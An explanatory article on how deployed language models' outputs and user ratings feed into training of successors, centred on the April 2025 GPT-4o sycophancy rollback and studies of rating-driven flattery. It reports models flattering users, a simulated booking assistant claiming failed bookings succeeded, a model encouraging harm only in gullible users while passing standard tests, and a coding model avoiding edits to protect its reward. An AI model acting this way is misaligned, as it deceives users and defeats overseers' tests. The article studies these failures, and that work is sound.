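# Feedback loops from deployed AI models into the training of their successors

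## What is a deployment feedback loop, and what does it run through?

A deployment feedback loop is a process in which a released AI model's behaviour changes the data or rewards that a developer uses to train a later version or a later model. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which write text by predicting one word or word fragment (a "token") at a time. People rate what these models write, complain about it and paste it into web pages, and the companies that build the models reuse a good deal of it. All of this can affect the next model.

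The idea is older than chatbots. *Performative Prediction* (2020), a paper in machine-learning theory, uses the word "performative" for predictions that change what they predict. Traffic forecasts move traffic. Forecasts of where crime will happen move police officers, who may then deter the crime. To the forecaster the world seems to have drifted, so he retrains his model on fresh data, and the old model has already left its mark on them. Language models are an odd case because their predictions are text and most of their training data are text too, so a model's output can go straight into the training set of a successor. ("Successor" here means any later model or updated version whose training can draw on an earlier model's outputs or on people's reactions to them.)

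### How a developer trains a chatbot

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why her bread came out dense. The chatbot says the dough probably needed longer to rise, which is sound advice, and adds that only a born baker would have thought to ask, which is flattery. The reply shows two things that matter later, some competence and a stylistic habit.

The competence comes mostly from pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are largely random. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time over millions of sentences, until "right", "around" and "back" are all likely endings. OpenAI described this stage as lasting months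 for GPT-4, an earlier model. After pre-training, a model can plausibly continue a paragraph about dense loaves because it has processed many like it, but it has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Using answers from existing models creates a small feedback loop. For example, either a professional baker or an earlier chatbot could write the example answer about dense bread. If the examples compliment the person asking, the new model learns to give compliments as well as baking advice.

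In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt (developers call these rollouts), and the training system gives each one a score, called the reward signal. The system then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the result depends on how much each signal counts. If the flattering drafts of the bread answer score slightly higher than the plain ones, for whatever reason, flattery becomes more common. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make up most of what developers call post-training.

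### Four routes back into training

**A user rates the answer.** If the woman presses the thumbs-up button, her click can become part of a reward signal in reinforcement learning. The developer decides whether to count ratings and how heavily. OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs data to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users too much. The conversation itself may also be used. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 states that chats may go into training when a user reports feedback through the thumbs buttons.

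How long the loop takes depends on how often the developer releases a new version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, is much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it, all in about five hours. The signal comes from how users respond to the model's work, so they don't need to press any button. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the company measured them itself.

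**The developer reuses the answer.** A developer can also put the bread answer, or thousands like it, into the next set of fine-tuning examples. It can get such answers from logged conversations or by prompting the model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Apart from that opt-out, the developer controls this route entirely.

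Much of what outsiders know about it comes from summaries that the EU's AI Act obliges developers to publish. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template covers scraped data, user data and synthetic data (text or other material that a model generated) separately, and it limits the detail to protect trade secrets. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, assessed 80 of the summaries and found vague and incomplete information. The summaries do give names and dates, but not amounts. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026 and Astra on 3 September, so text from one released model shaped another in under four and a half months.

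The loop can run faster than the release cycle, because a developer need not wait for a release. Anthropic reports that some of the synthetic data for Claude Opus 5 came from models it never released. No deployment takes place in such a case, but the mechanism is the same, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. The speed also makes errors hard to catch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward signal favoured a verbal tic, how the tic then appeared in rollouts, and how reusing rollouts as fine-tuning examples can entrench it. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause.

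**Someone posts the answer online.** The woman may paste the reply into a baking forum, where a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) collects it. Nobody who handles the text after her has to know that a chatbot wrote it. This route leads mainly into pre-training, and several parties control it. She decides whether to post, and the forum's owner can use robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to turn away GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. OpenAI and Anthropic also draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and both filter what they collect.

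Web crawling is usually the slowest route from a deployed model to its successor. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) puts the end of its web crawl at December 2025, about four months before release. Astra's crawl ended in May 2026, also about four months before release. A forum post from early January 2026 would therefore have missed GPT-5.5's crawl and could have reached Astra's users only in September, eight months later. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Pro a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 and a release date of November 2025, about ten months later. Anthropic's crawling for Claude Opus 5 ran into July 2026, the month of release, but the company does not state which training stage used the newest pages, and they may well have come too late for pre-training.

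**Users campaign.** Now suppose that a later version gives the same baking advice without the compliment, and people who liked the compliment protest. Their protest changes the successor only if people at the company decide to act on it in post-training, by altering the reward signals, the example answers or the personality settings. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, then restored it after complaints from subscribers who preferred its warmth. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that this feedback "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2". GPT-5.1 had appeared in November, about three months after the protest. The claim comes from the post announcing GPT-4o's final retirement, where OpenAI had a reason to reassure the model's admirers that newer models reflected their wishes. Still, the company makes similar statements in more routine documents. OpenAI's *Model Release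 Notes* credit user feedback for the tone of an update in March 2026.

### Search and memory

A chatbot's answers can change without any training, which can be mistaken for a feedback loop. One cause is retrieval, in which the chatbot looks up web pages while it answers. If the woman's forum post appears in its search results, the chatbot may repeat the post the same day without any change to its weights. The effect ends when the page is taken down. OpenAI runs a search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, separately from its training crawler, and lets site owners admit one and refuse the other. If a site admits both, OpenAI may use a single visit for both search and training.

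Memory is the other cause. ChatGPT's memory holds details a user has asked it to keep and, if she allows it, material from her past chats. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once said she liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Her memory does not change the answers other people get, but its effects can look like a trait of the model. OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Developers can also improve a system through memory alone. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their weights stay frozen while a memory system draws on feedback after each task, which can be as little as a single bit indicating right or wrong.

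Stored memories become training data only when the developer trains a model on them. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models when a user has left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on.

### Updates and new models

How a trait carries over also depends on the kind of successor. An update keeps the pre-trained model and changes the training that follows. Cursor adjusts Composer's existing weights every few hours, so a habit can persist because nothing has removed it. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o each involved new post-training, which OpenAI says starts from a pre-trained base, so a habit from the previous round has to be learned again from the examples or the rewards.

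A newly pre-trained model starts from scratch, so anything it shares with its predecessor must come through data, rewards or its developer's choices. This makes it a harder test of whether a loop exists than a model built on its predecessor. Version numbers don't show which kind a model is. OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", while Google says that Gemini 3.5 Flash, despite its similar version number, builds on Gemini 3 Pro.

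### Two questions

Does the loop amplify a trait? *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reduces the cycle to one line. Write Pₜ for the probabilities that the model of round t gives to each possible next token in a given context, and Qₜ for the frequencies of those tokens in the data for the next round, which mix real text with text from earlier models. With unlimited data and perfect training,

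Pₜ₊₁ = Qₜ

so the next model reproduces whatever proportions its training data contain. Say the chatbot compliments 10% of the people who ask about bread. If half of the new data is its own text and half is human text with no compliments, the next model compliments 5%, and the habit is fading. But if the developer uses only the chatbot's text, and keeps complimentary answers at twice the rate of plain ones because users rated them higher, the figure rises to about 18%. Copying by itself does not strengthen the habit. Selection does, and human text pulls the other way. The paper's own conclusion is that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises training even when synthetic data are abundant.

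Selection can also favor behavior that nobody meant to select. At Cursor, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it never wrote. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues report that its editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed and changed the reward.

The second question is what kind of trait the loop carries. The bread answer is hard to classify because one thumbs-up covers both the advice and the compliment. Some loops do separate the two. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes a model that attempts planning puzzles. The researchers discard every failed attempt, mix the successes into the original data and fine-tune the next generation on the result. Later generations solve more puzzles, using the simple plans of earlier ones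 as building blocks. A program can check whether a plan works, but nobody checks the woman's next loaf, and her rating reaches the developer before she has baked it.

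## What went wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

User ratings helped shape the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered people too much. OpenAI then published two accounts of what had happened, and employees later described the same decisions to journalists, so outsiders know more about this update than about most.

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, expecting users to notice only subtle changes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

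Users noticed straight away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes someone who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, highlighted a reply to a user who proposed selling literal excrement on a stick. The model called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and praised the user's instinct for balancing absurdity with marketing. The user said it also advised putting $30,000 into the business.

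Both users were testing how far the model would go, so their examples don't show how often ordinary people got such replies. OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This is more worrying than the jokes, because someone who asks in anger whether to quit their job may well act on the answer.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. This was quick because it didn't change the model's weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a much longer one on 2 May.

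### How the rewards changed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the error to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and the model drifted towards answers that were supportive but insincere. A compliment may please a user on the first day and irritate them by the tenth, but a thumbs-up given on the first day records only the pleasure.

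According to OpenAI's post of 2 May, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It does not explain what the primary signal measures or how much weight it lost.

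Some arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI published none. Suppose the primary signal scores the plain answer about bread 0.2 points above the flattering one, while a new signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 points above the plain one. If the new signal counts for a quarter of the total, the plain answer still wins:

0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = +0.075

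Now add a second change that leans the same way and also takes a quarter of the weight. The primary signal is down to half:

0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05

With both changes in place, the flattering answer scores higher, though an engineer who tested either change alone would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI does not claim that its other changes were reward signals, and fresher data, for instance, would have to affect the model in some other way. But any changes that nudge a model towards agreement can combine like this, even if each looks harmless alone.

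Ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, a tendency researchers have also studied in controlled experiments.

### Why review did not stop it

Before a release, OpenAI runs "offline evaluations", in which the new model answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and also tests the model's personality. The results for the April update generally looked good, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of release decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

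The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. Flattery fell outside that focus because the flattered user has no bad intentions and asks for nothing forbidden. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to decide whether to block a release.

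Next came the A/B test, in which a small share of users receives the new version while the rest keep the old one. According to the newspaper's account, engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, and the company used intelligence and safety scores to narrow them to a handful. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B tests preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the product team.

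OpenAI therefore used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to help train the model and, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, to evaluate it. If users reward flattery, such a test will tend to approve a flattering model. The A/B test is also a selection step, so picking the version that people return to most could favour a flattering candidate even if OpenAI had left ratings out of the reinforcement learning.

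The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before release and judge whether its manner seems right. OpenAI said that some testers felt the model was slightly off and worried about its tone and style, though it said nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the team had judged HH to be off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

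Both accounts could be true, since a discussion on Slack may never have become a formal objection, and OpenAI concedes that staff had talked about sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company has an interest in saying that no one gave a clear warning, while the employees, some of whom spoke anonymously, may remember their doubts as clearer than they were. On either account, managers relied on a favourable A/B test despite the unease of a group of experts. OpenAI has called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), who had found the first post thin and welcomed the second, thought this decision was the biggest mistake of the affair.

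### How far the diagnosis can be trusted

The evidence doesn't establish that thumbs-up clicks alone made ChatGPT flatter users. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment", saying that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Employees were more definite, saying that the teams that analyzed HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But this account comes from the same company and probably from the same internal inquiry, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

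Other causes remain possible, including memory, which sometimes aggravated the flattery, and the system prompt. Willison suspected an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" and believed that OpenAI had removed it as part of the fix, though he acknowledged that the company had not confirmed this. If he was right, some of the flattery came from that instruction rather than from ratings.

OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was a late-March release, known internally as GG, which was itself too flattering. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic. If GG already flattered people before OpenAI added the new signal, then something else was also making the model flattering. It could still have been ratings in another form. OpenAI's first post describes thumbs feedback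 as an ordinary part of shaping its models, whereas the second presents the signal as an addition, and Willison was surprised that the company had not used the data in this way years earlier. The two posts leave it unclear how much users' clicks shaped earlier versions.

OpenAI could settle much of this by retraining the April update several times, each time leaving out only the thumbs signal, only memory or only the fresher data, and scoring each version for sycophancy. It may have run something like this internally, but neither post includes such a comparison. Outsiders can't run the experiment because the weights, reward signals and ratings are private.

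Even if OpenAI's diagnosis is correct, the incident shows only one pass through the feedback loop. OpenAI rolled the update back too soon for anyone to see whether ratings of the April version would have made its successor even more flattering. The incident is good evidence that user reactions can change a model's manner in a single update and that a large developer can miss the change, but it is much weaker evidence of a trait growing from one generation to the next.

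User feedback also ended the episode. Users in the A/B tests had liked HH, but those who complained in public hated it. The complainers may have been unusual, or users may tire of flattery only after a few days, as OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback would suggest.

### What OpenAI changed

In its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even small updates. In its earlier post, it had promised to offer more choice of personalities and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

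Neither post promised to stop training on users' reactions, and long-term satisfaction is also a user reaction. Measuring it would catch flattery that people tire of but miss flattery that they keep coming back for. For example, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who talked to ChatGPT for hours every day through the spring and summer of 2025 while it endorsed their delusions. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people were hospitalised and three died. HH can't have caused most of this, because it was available for only a few days. The default model at the start of that period was GG, which OpenAI had kept because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

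Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, says that at least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o. It also cautions that the reported links between long conversations and deaths do not establish that the chatbot caused the deaths.

The first published sign that OpenAI had built the missing sycophancy test came with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card*, the model's safety report, lists less sycophancy among the main advances. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and were likely to draw out a bad response. According to *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the blog LessWrong, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, a 64% fall on a scale where lower is better. Digital Trends repeats a company claim of more than two-thirds,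 which must rest on some other measurement. OpenAI wrote, ran and marked the test itself, but a drop this large is unlikely to be noise.

Since then, the published measurements have focused more on users' mental health. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October 2025 reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour in sensitive conversations by 65–80%, and it introduces a test of emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. By then, subscribers who missed GPT-4o had already persuaded OpenAI to bring it back.

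OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, has a section on emotional reliance but none on sycophancy. In the emotional reliance test, a simulated user designed to be difficult holds a long conversation with the model, and a grader measures the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policy. The previous default, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 0.989, and the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961. OpenAI did not consider the drop statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had described an earlier dip the same way.

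On the corresponding test for conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, a significant drop from 0.967. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in bad responses during online experiments and would keep monitoring. The tests use deliberately hard cases, and the new score was still higher than those of versions from earlier in the year. But OpenAI had promised after April 2025 to block releases based on imperfect measurements even when online results looked good, and it used online results to justify this release.

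GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the emotional-reliance test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But emotional reliance and sycophancy are different problems. A chatbot could encourage a user to see more of her friends and still tell her that a bad business plan is brilliant.

Outside evidence mostly points to improvement. Digital Trends reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. Users are divided. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* quotes people who think the flattery is as bad as ever, though its writer got a different impression after trying five ways to provoke it.

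It's also possible that some of the flattery has become harder to spot. *GPT-5s Are Alive* compares this to how people learn to hide their flattery when others object to the obvious kind. It accepts that toning down the extreme version was a large improvement, but argues that training against one visible symptom won't work in the long run. Nobody has shown that GPT-5 learned to hide its flattery. But a test built from messages that provoke obvious flattery would be poorly suited to detecting the hidden kind, and so would thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

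## Why does training on user ratings favour agreement?

A thumbs-up records that one person liked an answer shortly after reading it, but people can like an answer that does not help them. Reinforcement learning on these ratings will therefore make pleasing but unhelpful answers more common along with the useful ones, unless some other signal discourages the unhelpful ones.

### Who rates, and what they can judge

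Users choose whether to rate a response, so those who do are not a random sample. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and warned that such data may over-represent problematic exchanges. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer plain errors to report, so personal and emotional conversations could make up a growing share of the ratings. In those conversations, the response that pleases someone is especially likely to differ from the one that helps them.

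Some of the people an answer affects never get to rate it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half talked to a chatbot that took their side about as readily as commercial models do, and half to one that did not. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality (about half a point on a seven-point scale), trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, and that person could not rate its answers.

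These participants filled in a questionnaire after one conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how often a similar user would click thumbs-up, or whether the appeal lasts. But Cheng and colleagues found the same shift in people's judgment when the flattering reply was neutral and machine-like rather than chatty. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a further experiment, in which it made no difference whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI.

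Even a careful rater may lack the information to judge. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list several reasons why ratings mislead: people like having their views confirmed, they rate before the consequences arrive, and they cannot see everything the chatbot did, for example when a tool it uses to book a flight fails. A few may also rate strategically, to push the model towards bad behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds the rater's state when judging as a source of bias, and proposes a way to audit for it.

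Sharma and colleagues searched Claude data for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The approval rate was still above average where there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and immediately wished they hadn't. So users penalise harm in their ratings, provided that they recognise it before they rate. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply.

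### From approval to reward

Suppose a developer already has a primary reward signal that favours accurate, useful answers, and adds users' ratings to it with a weight w. An honest answer about the bread scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on ratings. A flattering one, which praises the woman and skips over her mistake, scores 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) The flattering answer wins when

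0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w

which means when w is greater than 0.5.

| Weight on ratings (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The threshold is the honest answer's lead on the primary signal (0.2) divided by the flattering answer's lead on ratings (0.4), so it differs from question to question. If the woman asked whether she had been unfair to her sister, the primary signal might be based on little evidence, and the honest answer might lead by only 0.05. Any weight above 0.125 would then favour flattery. A weight that is safe for baking and arithmetic can be too high for personal advice, and the developer normally trains one model for both.

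The flattering answer doesn't take over as soon as it scores higher. How far the model moves depends on how hard the developer optimises, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the relationship for an idealised case. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They assume that training maximises reward while paying a penalty for straying from the original model. The trained model then gives answer y with probability

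π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(βr(y))

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. With only two kinds of answer, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(β × gap), where the gap is flattery's lead in reward.

At w = 1, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If the original model flatters 10% of the time, training raises that to 45% at β = 10 and 86% at β = 20. If the developer had chosen w = 0.25, the honest answer would lead by 0.1, and training at β = 10 would cut flattery to about 4%.

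Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can lead to a model that flatters most of the time. Developers often collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks one, and then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the difference in reward between two answers equal to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If people choose the flattering answer 55% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Heavy optimisation can amplify the effect of this small difference. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it needs a different formula, but a developer who turns it into a score and optimises that score faces the same problem.

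In theory, training on user ratings does not amplify agreement with a mistake if the original model almost never makes that agreement, because there is little to amplify. The derivation assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has.

Shapira and colleagues tested the central prediction with publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative suggestion of the wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then compared the average scores. The reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the questions where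 agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the remaining majority.

The researchers also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because people tend to approve of answers that share their misconceptions. They did not test this, but ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up are rating replies to their own prompts.

### What happens when models train on approval

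The idea that people's ratings encourage sycophancy predates the GPT-4o incident. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

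The same researchers tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. The test deliberately favoured the sycophantic answers, since the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The result is therefore best read as a warning about models persuasive enough to write such answers routinely. It also suggests that corrections lose partly because they are curt, which a developer can fix without adding flattery.

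Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback on arguments to what the user seemed to like, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers applied best-of-N selection to an earlier model, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so some of the behaviour came from earlier training.

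Williams and colleagues trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though the users were simulated. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate the conversations. They updated the model after each round of ratings. In one setting, users discussed temptations such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. In another, they asked the chatbot to book something, and the booking tool failed. The others involved advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

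Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging the temptations of users who rewarded it for doing so. The booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users who could not see the error gave it good ratings. The political chatbot, already agreeable, began to endorse even extreme opinions.

Most real users would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users doing so, and included clues to those users' gullibility in the background information. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because the tests included nobody who resembled the vulnerable 2%.

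This experiment shows how targeting could arise, but not how often it does. The simulated users were crude, and the researchers call the feedback in the harmful-advice setting unrealistic. Real products also combine ratings with other rewards. But the 2% result gives reason to doubt that a sensible majority will outvote the few who reward bad behaviour, because if a model can tell users apart, the majority's ratings don't affect how it treats the minority.

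### How strong is the preference for flattery?

Agreement is often the right response. If a user correctly suspects that her dough needed longer to rise, a chatbot should agree, and her thumbs-up rewards accuracy. Earlier studies may have mistaken some of these ratings for a preference for flattery.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tried to separate the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a Meta study. They had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then compared how often the more agreeable answer was preferred with how often the less agreeable one was. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset (a larger sample of the one from 2023), 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in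 Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie, and the gaps were often largest where the user was right.

They conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they like agreement. An earlier analysis in *ELEPHANT* (2025) partly supports this. Among 1,404 requests for personal advice in other preference datasets, the preferred answers were more emotionally validating and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. People may care more about a gentle manner than about having their assumptions confirmed.

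However, the averages don't show how much the datasets differed when users made invalid moral claims or misjudged a personal conflict. In these cases, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was the more agreeable one by a margin of 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. The margin in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes questions to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. Of these datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most like a thumbs button, because ordinary users vote for whichever answer they personally prefer. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so the contrast doesn't prove that the kind of rater is responsible. Even a gap of a few points can matter under strong optimisation, as the 55% example showed.

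Another challenge is that some sycophancy may come from other parts of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored every released checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of three training pipelines for validating users and similar habits. Sycophancy is hard to measure in models fresh out of pre-training, because only 15–48% of their answers were coherent and addressed the user's situation, compared with over 90% for most later checkpoints.

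### Can a developer keep the ratings and lose the bias?

There is a good case for keeping ratings, because users report failures that a developer's staff didn't think to test for, including broken code, misread questions and answers in the wrong language. Ratings can even work against flattery. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, rewards depend on the average of the log-odds, so a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose people slightly prefer the agreeable answer, 55% to 45%, in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth it is so bad that only 5% choose it. The average log-odds for the agreeable answer is then about −0.11, so the reward favours correction overall. Users who consistently reject the worst flattery can therefore help a lot, provided they recognise it.

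One proposed correction is to measure satisfaction later, which OpenAI promised to do after withdrawing the April 2025 update. The woman's rating would be more informative after she had baked another loaf. The regretful users in the Claude data support this, since they rated the chatbot lower once they saw the damage. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that the chatbot encouraged kept believing them, so they would probably give it another thumbs-up a month later. Return visits are an even worse measure, since people in the quarrel experiment were more willing to go back to the flattering chatbot. None of these studies trained a model on satisfaction measured days or weeks later. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable for them to learn much, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods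 improve.

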